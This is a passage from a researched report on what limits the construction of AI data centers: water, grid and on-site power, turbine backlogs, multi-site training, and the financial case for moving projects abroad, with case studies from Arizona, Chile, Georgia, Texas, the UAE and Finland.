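Construction also needs water. In April a contractor trucked water from a city hydrant to the site to control dust. The city revoked the contractor's meter and demanded that Beale replace 2 acre-feet, about 650,000 gallons. It also began asking applicants where they would use hydrant water, according to KGUN9's *Tucson changes water access rules after Project Blue water use*. In May the county cited the contractor for failing to control dust, and Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another supply. In July a recycling business stopped providing water to the construction crews after a public backlash, according to Cree (2026) in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*.

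The project continued despite this. Drillers had finished the wells by December 2026, and Beale said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

Tucson's refusal probably reduced the campus's water use a great deal, but it also switched the supply from treated wastewater to groundwater. Sharon Megdal, of the University of Arizona's Water Resources Research Center, thinks the site will use much less than its permits allow. She told KGUN9 in *Well permits disclose how Project Blue will get its water* that she would still have preferred a large utility to supply it, because utilities plan for the whole region. The air-cooled design will need more electricity than an evaporative one, and electricity was the residents' other main concern.

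### A court ruling in Santiago

Google's planned data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, faced a longer delay. In 2020, environmental authorities approved a design that could pump up to 169 liters a second (3.9 million gallons a day) from wells. Central Chile had been in drought for about a decade, and a local group campaigned against the plan. Google offered to switch to air cooling.

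In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, more than four years after the original approval, Google said it would restart the approval process with an air-cooled design. Offering a dry design therefore did not prevent a long delay once the court had found fault with the permit. In Uruguay, Google also changed its plans from water cooling to air cooling after protests during the severe drought of 2023.

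### When a utility refuses

In Newton County, Georgia, a data center project asked in 2025 for about 6 million gallons of water a day, possibly all the county had to spare. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said, according to Han and colleagues. The county is planning upgrades, but it expects the upgrades and other growth to raise water rates by 33 percent over two years unless it finds outside funding. Rates usually rise by about 2 percent a year.

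In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works, in Iowa, announced that it would consider new data centers only if they used technology that significantly reduced their peak water demand. A developer could meet that condition by changing the cooling system, whereas in Newton County even a modest request might have to wait for new capacity.

The data center industry can grow where water capacity is limited, as it has in Loudoun County, in northern Virginia. The local utility, Loudoun Water, serves data centers with about 4,000 MW of computing load. Most of them rely mainly on dry coolers, and on their busiest day of 2024 they withdrew 10.9 million gallons. Han and colleagues estimate that the data centers would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons if they had all used evaporative cooling, while the utility had less than 30 million to spare.

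Scarce water was probably only one reason the county's data centers chose dry cooling, but they didn't need evaporation to reach 4,000 MW. Dry cooling does make them use more electricity. If evaporation would have cut their summer peak by even 10 percent, dry cooling added more than 400 MW to demand on a crowded grid.

### How much water limits AI

ITIF argues that the United States has no universal water problem. It estimates that data centers account for less than 1 percent of national water consumption, even with power plants included, and that cooling technology can cut their on-site use to almost nothing. It also thinks water is a convenient objection for people who dislike data centers for other reasons.

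Han and colleagues agree that the national total is modest, but they consider it the wrong measure because a town can't draw on spare water in another state. A site with low annual water use can still use up a town's spare capacity during a heat wave. ITIF acknowledges serious shortages in parts of the West, including areas near Phoenix that limit all development because they have no more drinking water to allocate. ITIF's summary understates the local evidence, though that evidence mostly concerns evaporative cooling.

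Water shortages have not kept developers away from dry regions. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. In November 2026, SpaceX proposed building Arizona's largest data center near Willcox Playa, where farms have depleted the groundwater for decades (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*).

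Water seems unlikely to matter more than power in choosing sites for AI campuses within five years, because a developer who can't get water can use dry cooling but still needs electricity to run the chips. The consulting firm E3 does expect water to become the bigger factor in choosing sites by then, according to Han and colleagues.

The main drawback of doing without water is therefore a loss of computing. If the 500 MW campus can't get a larger power supply, the yearly difference between the two Nevada sites implies that dry cooling would reduce its computing by 6 to 9 percent. If hardware efficiency keeps improving at the 33 percent a year that EPRI measured, newer chips would make up for that loss in about four months. The loss could be larger in a hot climate, where the campus must have enough power for cooling on the hottest afternoon of the year, unless it slows its computing for those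 few hours.

For AI as a whole, water mainly affects how data centers are cooled. It can delay a particular campus by years if the design relies on evaporative cooling and the utility has to build new capacity, or if a court finds fault with the permit. If a government refused data centers water to slow AI, the main effect would be that they used more electricity, unless it also refused them the extra power.

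## On-site power, multi-site training and the pace of construction

A developer who can't get a grid connection can generate electricity on site. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but it can be available years sooner. How much slow grid connections hold back frontier developers depends on how quickly they can build their own supply and whether they can split a training run between several smaller sites.

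### Putting a price on the wait

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to power an AI training site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, the site's own gas plant with diesel backup, and a solar farm with batteries. The modeled site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and needs up to about 131 MW. The off-grid supplies must meet its full demand in at least 99 percent of the hours in a year.

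Solar panels, batteries and chips use direct current (DC), while the grid uses alternating current (AC). A conventional solar farm converts its output to AC, and the servers then convert it back. Newkirk and colleagues also modeled a site that uses DC throughout. It needs no inverters and loses less energy, which makes its electricity 18 percent (9 cents per kWh) cheaper on average. In the Permian Basin of west Texas, power costs 27 cents per kWh from the DC system and 33 cents from the AC version.

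The cost of solar depends less on a site's yearly sunshine than on its longest cloudy spell, because the batteries have to last through it. A site in western Colorado came out at 21 cents and one in foggy northern California at 61 cents, although they get almost the same annual sunlight.

Grid power would generally be cheapest if the developer could have it at once. To account for the wait, Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing that the developer forgoes:

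adjusted cost = (*K* + *V*) / *E*

Here *K* is the cost of building and running the power supply, *V* is the value of the computing lost while waiting for power, and *E* is the electricity delivered over the project's life. They discounted all three by 7 percent a year, so later years count for less. For *V*, they multiplied the number of idle chips by the hours of waiting and by $2.40, the hourly market rent for an H100.

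At that rent, 100,000 chips that sit idle for a year forgo 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion. Each chip draws about 1 kW on average, including its share of the cooling, so the site uses about 876 GWh in a full year. Applying the formula to a 27-year period, with solar at the Permian Basin price and grid power at 6 cents, gives:

| | Solar, 2-year wait | Grid, 3-year wait | Grid, 5-year wait |
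|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost per kWh | $0.27 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Computing forgone, discounted | $3.9 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Computing forgone per kWh delivered | $0.43 | $0.67 | $1.25 |
| Adjusted cost per kWh | $0.70 | $0.73 | $1.31 |

With a five-year wait, the grid is by far the most expensive option, even though its electricity costs less than a quarter as much as solar. With a three-year wait, the two options cost almost the same, and the grid would be cheaper wherever solar cost more than about 31 cents per kilowatt-hour. The wait matters so much because a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents from the grid, runs one chip for about an hour and supports $2.40 worth of computing.

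Solar with DC wiring had the lowest adjusted cost at 85 percent of locations on the map. The grid was cheapest at the other 15 percent, including parts of East Texas and Georgia, where industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years. Gas took four years and was almost never cheapest. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed three years for gas instead, solar's share fell to 55 percent, while gas was cheapest at 35 percent of locations and the grid at 9 percent. These percentages count locations rather than planned capacity, much of which is in Texas and Georgia.

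### The assumptions that matter most

The result depends heavily on solar taking only 24 months. Newkirk and colleagues took that figure from an earlier study and checked it with industry experts, but they assumed the developer could get the land without delay. If the panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, the modeled site needs about 1,700 acres of them, and the hypothetical 500 MW campus about 6,400 acres, or ten square miles. Neighbors who object to a data center may well object to the solar panels too. A one-year zoning dispute would raise the adjusted cost of solar in the example from $0.70 to $0.94, well above the cost of grid power with a three-year wait.

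The grid waits of two and a half to five years come from records of power plants that connected between 2018 and 2023, because comparable records for large customers don't exist. Works in Progress puts the median wait for a power plant at 55 months, up from less than 20 months in 2005, but a data center in the same area could have a longer or shorter wait. The model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades that a large customer may need, and including it would make solar look even better.

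The value of a chip-hour is more debatable. The $2.40 rent covers chip wear, the building, staff and profit. A developer that expects power in five years won't buy chips in the first year, so waiting costs it the profit but not the whole rent. At the prices used earlier for the 500 MW campus, chip wear comes to about 54 cents per chip-hour, which leaves at most $1.86. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so subtracting building and staff costs too could make the grid the better choice across much of the map. But Newkirk and colleagues point out that a company racing to train a frontier model may value its chip time at far more than the market rent.

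The DC wiring is also unproven at this scale. Some of the equipment that protects it against faults is not yet on the market, and few electricians are trained to install it. A developer could use conventional AC wiring instead, at a higher cost.

### What developers build on site

Developers who generate their own power have mostly chosen gas, despite solar's advantage in the model. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers would build and run their own off-grid supply. Others would combine grid power with a smaller amount of on-site generation. These are plans, like the 26 GW of on-site gas that data centers in Texas have permits for, so they are weak evidence of how much on-site power is running.

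Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, gives a better idea of what well-funded developers are doing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found all seven of its US sites under active development in April:

| Site | Planned GW | Power source | Construction began | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
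| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On-site, type unknown | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Grid | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

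The sites that use on-site gas account for 5.4 GW, more than half of the total. Abilene had earlier start and completion dates, but the two sites that rely on gas alone aren't due to finish any sooner than the large grid-powered sites in Wisconsin and Michigan. On-site gas may still save time, because the developers probably chose the grid where a utility could offer an early date and gas where it couldn't.

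Plans for on-site power have grown quickly. When Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* in October 2025, it knew of no planned AI data center that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid. Six months later, Stargate had two gas-powered sites of about 2 GW each under construction. But gas can also run into permit problems. State regulators blocked the gas pipeline for one of the two sites, Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

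### Turbine backlogs and xAI's permits

Anyone who wants to copy these projects now has to wait for turbines. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model, but assumed three years in their own calculations because that was the fastest delivery a manufacturer had reported. They added a year for the construction that can't start until the turbines arrive. By the same method, a five-year wait for turbines means a gas plant would take six years, longer than any of the grid waits in their model. Developers with turbines already on order therefore have an advantage that newcomers can't quickly match.

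Some developers have avoided the wait by renting turbines or using many small ones. xAI did this in Memphis so it could run Colossus 1 before the local utility could supply all the power the site needed. In August 2025, EPRI reported that xAI was relying on gas generators until the site could draw 300 MW from the grid, which xAI expected to happen that fall.

In June 2025, TechCrunch reported in an article cited by EPRI that xAI was facing a lawsuit for running more than 400 MW of turbines without air permits. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need them. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and local groups appealed. For Colossus 2, xAI put more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it again started running them as temporary equipment.

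The dispute has not stopped xAI from building. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of computing hardware, the second most of any site that Epoch AI tracks. Regulators could have delayed both sites, probably by months, by requiring permits before the turbines started. xAI built quickly partly because it acted before regulators had decided whether it needed permission, and other developers may not want to take that legal risk.

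### How fast the largest sites are growing

According to Epoch AI, the record for the power of computing hardware at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing per watt rises about 40 percent a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of improvements in hardware efficiency.

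The power capacity of AI data center sites is growing slightly faster than the power needed for frontier training runs, which has roughly doubled each year. EPRI projected in 2025 that the largest runs would need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The New Carlisle site is already large enough for a 1 GW run, although its owner may split its capacity among many jobs.

The sites now under construction would not keep up this pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, but the ten-month trend would give about 3,600 MW by then. Developers could still start a larger site, since gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build, but they would have to start very soon and have the power already arranged.

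Abilene has the most detailed construction record of the Stargate sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025, sixteen months later. The computing hardware there then grew as follows:

| Date | Buildings running | Computing hardware (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 |
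| December 2025 | 2 | 206 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 |

Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the September 2026 figure. The November figure is an estimate that assumes the last two buildings took as long as earlier ones. If that estimate is right, the campus was finished slightly later than Epoch AI had projected in April, and the whole project took about 29 months, while grid work often takes five to ten years.

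Abilene had a head start, though, because the site already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022. After an expansion in 2024, it could power the first two buildings while work continued on a 1 GW substation. A developer that starts on farmland with no substation will probably take longer or rely more on its own generators.

Satellite images can also make a site look further along than it is. Four buildings at Abilene looked complete in March 2026, so Epoch AI first reported 0.6 GW in operation there, including cooling. After Oracle said that only 200 MW was running, Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW. The images don't show whether power, chips or testing was holding up the finished buildings.

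Other sites have also grown roughly as forecast. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers to reach 1 GW during the year. By November, New Carlisle had passed that level counting only its computing hardware, and Colossus 2 and Abilene had probably passed it counting cooling and other equipment as well. Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at close to 1 GW could be above or below it.

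### Training one model at 23 sites

If no single site can supply enough power for a training run, a company can divide the run among several. An October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI describes how a company could do this with 10 GW, enough for a run about 100 times larger than the one that produced Grok 4. The summary mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed example has 23. Each would be next to an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect them.

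In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training data. It calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change to improve the results. The sites then exchange and combine these calculations, update their copies identically and start on the next batch.

Exchanging the results is the difficult part, because the chips may have to wait while the data travel. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and 1.8 million updates over 100 days, or one update about every 4.8 seconds. To extend the run by no more than 5 percent, each exchange has to take less than about a quarter of a second. The time it takes is roughly

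*t* = *d* × 5 microseconds per km + *S* / *B*

where *d* is the length of the network, *S* is the amount of data in one exchange, and *B* is the capacity of the connection. The distance of 4,800 km accounts for only 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes about 195 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, so the total is about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit.

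Each link would need thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the links would be affordable. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. In the worst case, the training run would take five days longer.

Companies have tried this only on a much smaller scale. Nvidia has tested training across two data centers 1,000 km apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters, about 1/200 the size of the one in the example. Connecting 23 sites would create many more points where a failure could interrupt the run.

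The electricity may be harder to find than the fiber. The plants in the example have spare capacity because they run mainly at times of peak demand. The largest, in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could over a year. But the grid needs them most at those peaks, and PJM, the grid operator for much of the same area, has since fallen short of its reserve target in two auctions. The data centers would have to cut their demand at peak times or bring additional generation. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to have that much power to offer, and uses them only to show that enough capacity may exist nearby.

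Epoch AI expects companies to choose large single sites when they can. A single campus needs only one set of permits and one workforce, and engineers don't have to coordinate distant clusters. It also suits any training method, while a future method that needs more communication between chips might run badly across a continent. Multiple sites have advantages when power is scarce. Utilities often prefer smaller customers because they are easier to replace if an AI company fails, and even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. For runs above 10 GW, Epoch AI therefore expects companies to connect several sites, each using between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

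By December 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building connected gigawatt-scale data centers, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

If a company splits a training run across 23 sites and a county turns one down, the company loses only about 4 percent of the planned power and can look for a replacement. But it also needs approval in 23 places. If each had a 70 percent chance of approving, the company would have to propose about 33 sites to get 23, so widespread opposition could still be expensive.

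### From "likely to bind first" to a weaker limit

In 2024, Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first limit on the growth of training, followed by chip manufacturing. It estimated that a single campus could reach 2 to 5 GW by 2030 and that a network of sites could supply one training run with about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. It still expected enough power for runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

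That analysis assumed that US AI data centers would have about 30 GW by 2030. Worldwide AI capacity reached 30 GW by the end of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the buildout has clearly outpaced the utility forecasts of 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. It has also considered a hypothetical national project that could requisition electricity from nearby power plants, and concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

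Some developers have described power as a more serious limit. Mark Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. This is fairly direct evidence that power was limiting at least one large company then, though it predates most of the sites now running. Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and said that meeting this need would be a significant challenge. AI companies have a reason to stress the difficulty because they want faster permits and more power lines, but they also know their own plans better than outside analysts do.

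The construction records suggest that securing power now raises the leading developers' costs and delays them by some months, but doesn't stop them from building larger sites each year. They can pay for gas, choose among states and take over sites that others give up. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, it moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Developers without turbines on order or a place in a connection queue are in a worse position, and many of them would have rented their buildings to AI companies.

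SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW of data centers in 2027, a large share of them for AI. If that happens, the 50 GW that Anthropic expected the industry to need also looks attainable. A shortage of turbines or grid equipment would probably affect the capacity due in 2028 first, because builders haven't started on most of it.

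## Financial models of whether constrained projects move abroad

If most US states delayed or blocked data centers, some of those projects might move abroad. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compare the returns on data centers in ten countries, using a financial model they built at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

### The cost of a year's delay

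The model places the same hypothetical 100 MW AI data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, with new chips every four years and a resale value at the end, and discounts future cash by about 6 percent a year. For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues average two cases. In one, the site waits for a grid connection, and in the other it starts on its own gas turbines or engines and connects later.

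On these assumptions a US site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much value it loses if one thing changes:

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

In the model, a year's delay costs about $550 million, or about 5.5 percent of the site's value. Doubling the electricity price costs less because power takes up under 5 percent of revenue in the baseline. A company could therefore pay twice the usual US price for power and still be better off if that got the site running a year sooner.

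Discounting explains nearly all of this cost. If the whole $10 billion arrives a year later, its present value falls by

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion

In the model, then, an owner who faces a delay buys chips later, sells computing later and earns about the same. Newkirk and colleagues, who counted the rent lost while chips sit idle, put the cost of a year's wait about three times higher per megawatt. A frontier developer that starts late might also lose customers and be slower to develop its next model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe these effects, but their $550 million figure can't include much of them.

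### Which countries come out ahead

The model's times to power largely determine its ranking. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to first chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the other countries, it takes two to three years.

The UAE ranks first and the United States second, with a site in the UAE worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. Adding a year to every US project would lower the value of a US site by 5.5 percent and drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Sites in Finland, Canada and India must therefore already be worth within about 5.5 percent of a US site. The United States would rise to first if its projects took nine months less.

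These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. A 5 percent rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so roughly 2 percent more revenue in the United States would cancel the UAE's lead. The model uses the same revenue everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older chip, most countries' prices fell within a 10 percent band, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher.

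Tax policy could also change the ranking. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators, but the ranking excludes it because the details were unsettled. The tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, enough in an optimistic case to put India above the United States.

### Projects and risks outside the model

A 100 MW site could handle frontier training in mid-2024, but the largest sites are now about ten times that size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances of a 1 GW campus are similar to those of a 100 MW site because most costs scale with computing hardware. That is reasonable for costs but less so for waiting times, since a utility that can find 100 MW within two years may be unable to supply 1 GW.

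The model starts measuring time only when a project has its major permits and a plan for power. It leaves out site selection, zoning and early land permits, the stages at which American towns most often refuse data centers. An industry operator told the researchers that power is a greater bottleneck than permitting, because specialist firms seek permits for several sites at once and sell the sites that get them. This may be true for a company that can buy a permitted site, but the model can't show what happens if local opposition makes such sites scarce.

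Much of the relevant data is private, so the estimated times to power depend heavily on judgment. For the United States, the researchers started with 20 sites in Epoch AI's database. Sites that used on-site power had taken an average of 13 months, and grid-powered sites 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have since grown and the database may favor fast projects, then averaged the two to get 24. The UAE estimate depends largely on a single project, Stargate UAE, and the estimate for India's grid mainly on two. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in the times outside the United States, so the UAE's two-month lead is weak evidence that projects get power sooner there.

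They also claim that without on-site power, American timelines would be closer to Germany's. Their own figures don't support this, because a grid-powered US site takes 30 months in them, a year less than the German average.

### Does a higher return mean that projects move?

The UAE is the better choice under the model, but about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. This is only weak evidence about future choices, because many of those clusters were built before the Gulf states became serious competitors. Still, 3.5 percent of $10 billion is $350 million per site, and a company that stays in the United States may expect risks abroad to cost it more than that.

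The model also estimates the value of one additional site, but not how many such sites a country could host. A return that attracts the first 100 MW could disappear once developers use up the spare grid capacity.

A developer who loses a rezoning vote in one county also has no reason to expect an extra year of delay at every other American site. The scenario in which the United States falls to fifth therefore fits a national halt better than a local moratorium. A shortage of turbines or transformers could also delay projects across the country, but it would delay many projects abroad too, so developers would have less reason to move.

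### Chip exports and model weights

American export rules determine who can put advanced AI chips in many countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying customers with a US headquarters or parent company, if the exporter reports the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company could therefore move a project to Malaysia without a license, while a local developer would need one.

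The UAE has a narrower exemption. Under a July 2026 rule, UAE government agencies and eight American companies can receive advanced chips in the country without a license, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The eight companies include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic. G42, the Emirati company leading the country's largest AI campus, has approval for only 270 days, until April 2027, after which it must qualify as a US company or apply again.

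According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the UAE also agreed to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. A campus in the UAE may therefore replace one in the United States but also help pay for another there.

Security is another obstacle to moving abroad. A company that trains a model at a foreign site has to store the model's trained parameters, or weights, there, and anyone who steals them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Inference carries the same risk, since the weights have to be on the site's chips to answer users. The November rule formally removed an earlier export control on the weights of very advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Whether to put a model abroad now depends more on how far a company trusts the host country and its own security. Phillips-Robins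 and colleagues worry about the Gulf states' close ties to China.

### War and power supply in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target.

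The Carnegie ranking ignores the war, but the researchers modeled two war scenarios separately:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

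Even the second scenario may underestimate the cost of insurance. The researchers cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the insured value. At EPRI's price of $36 billion per GW, a 100 MW site costs $3.6 billion, so insuring it at that rate would cost $180 million a year. Four years of such premiums would cost more than a year's delay. However, premiums would probably fall after the fighting ended, and an owner might insure only part of the site.

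The war has already changed the UAE's plans. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the government was revising its plan for a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi. It would probably spread everything after the first phase over several sites, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the data centers would make them harder to destroy, but each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. Large training runs would also need fast links between the sites.

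The Gulf's other constraint is the size of its grids. The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025. A further 10 GW of data centers running all year would add 87.6 TWh, which is about half of the UAE's 2025 use and about 11 percent of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

The UAE can add power quickly because state-backed companies plan power plants, lines and much of the demand together. One project due in 2027 combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock for $6.1 billion, about a sixth of the cost of a 1 GW campus at EPRI's price. The UAE could therefore probably host several more gigawatts if it started building the supply now, but it couldn't absorb 10 GW of blocked American projects within a year or two.

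### Finland's order to Google

Finland ranks just behind the United States in the Carnegie model, partly because its agencies review different permits at the same time. In October 2026, the country's supervisory agency ordered a Google subsidiary to stop clearing trees, blasting rock and building roads at two planned data center sites, in Muhos and Kajaani, and Google agreed to comply. The work can't resume until the environmental assessments are complete, according to Helsinki Times' *Google ordered to halt data centre works in Finland over environmental concerns*.

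UNN's *Google was ordered to halt the construction of data centers in Finland* reports that Google had cleared 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and almost 200 at Kajaani. The two sites belong to a €13 billion program for 2027 and 2028. The authorities expected to finish the assessments by the end of 2026, and Google could continue planning and surveys in the meantime, so the order itself may delay the projects by only a few months.

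Wider opposition could have a longer effect. More than 96,000 people signed an initiative for a data center levy and closer oversight, according to UA.News' *Finland halts Google data center preparatory work*. Its organizers want to protect the reliability and price of electricity, as do opponents in Ohio and Texas. Tapani Väistölä of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation blamed an "overheated market" that rushes companies and pressures small, inexperienced municipalities. If he is right, moving projects out of the United States to escape opposition could provoke more of it abroad.

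### The main overseas campuses

The largest overseas projects are still far behind the leading American sites:

| Project | Planned scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | First 200 MW due in 2026; later phases only planned |
| Northumberland, England | 720 MW | Due to start in 2030 and finish in 2036 |
| EU "gigafactories" | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | No construction as of June 2026 |
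| Google's program in Finland | €13 billion across four locations | Site preparation halted at two locations in October 2026 |

Stargate UAE is the most advanced of the new gigawatt-scale projects. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, said in August that it had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In June, officials promised 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That looks optimistic, since other accounts give 200 MW, and The National reported in late October that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed. Even if the 200 MW opens on time, it will be about a fifth of the computing hardware already running at New Carlisle.

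Europe is further behind. When the Carnegie paper came out in June, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. At Abilene, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips draw a little over 200 MW, so five EU sites, each with 100,000 similar chips, would together draw only about 1 GW.

### Blocking 10 GW

Suppose American refusals block 10 GW of AI data centers, and developers rebuild 70 percent of that capacity elsewhere, nine months late. Then 3 GW is lost and 7 GW is delayed. The delay reduces use by 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 GW-years, where one GW-year is 1 GW used for a year.

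In general, if *B* is the blocked capacity, *s* the share rebuilt and *t* the delay in years:

lost capacity = *B* × (1 − *s*)

computing time lost to delay = *B* × *s* × *t*

The delay is a one-time loss, while the missing 3 GW costs another 3 GW-years every year. Over the first three years after the planned opening, the total loss is 3 × 3 + 5.25 = 14.25 GW-years, out of the 30 that the original campuses would have supplied. With other shares, the results are:

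| Share rebuilt | Capacity lost (GW) | Lost to delay (GW-years) | Total lost over three years (GW-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 2.25 | 23.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 70% | 3 | 5.25 | 14.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

As developers rebuild a larger share of the capacity, the loss from delay grows because more capacity arrives late, but the total loss still falls. A longer delay can outweigh that improvement. If developers rebuild 70 percent but take 18 months longer than planned, the total loss is 19.5 GW-years, slightly more than if they rebuild half with a nine-month delay.

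The 70 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the share for AI campuses, and the shifts from Singapore and Dublin mostly involved ordinary cloud computing. Ten gigawatts is also more than four times the 2.3 GW SemiAnalysis expected local pauses in the United States to delay.

The Carnegie times offer a rough check on the nine months. Suppose a developer loses its US site nine months after approval, when it had 15 months to go, and moves at once to a site that already has its permits:

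| New site | Time to power (months) | Opens late by (months) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, without war delays | 22 | 7 |
| Another US state | 24 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 19 |
| Germany | 42 | 27 |

A nine-month delay is therefore plausible only if the developer has a permitted backup site in a fast location. If it first has to find land and get it rezoned, the delay could easily double. A developer that pursues several sites at once could lose less time.

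The calculation also assumes that power limits total computing. If chips are scarcer than power, losing 3 GW of sites may reduce computing very little. If suitable sites are scarce everywhere, a displaced campus may take a connection that another AI company would have used, which would make the loss greater than the table shows.

### Another state, an ally or a rival

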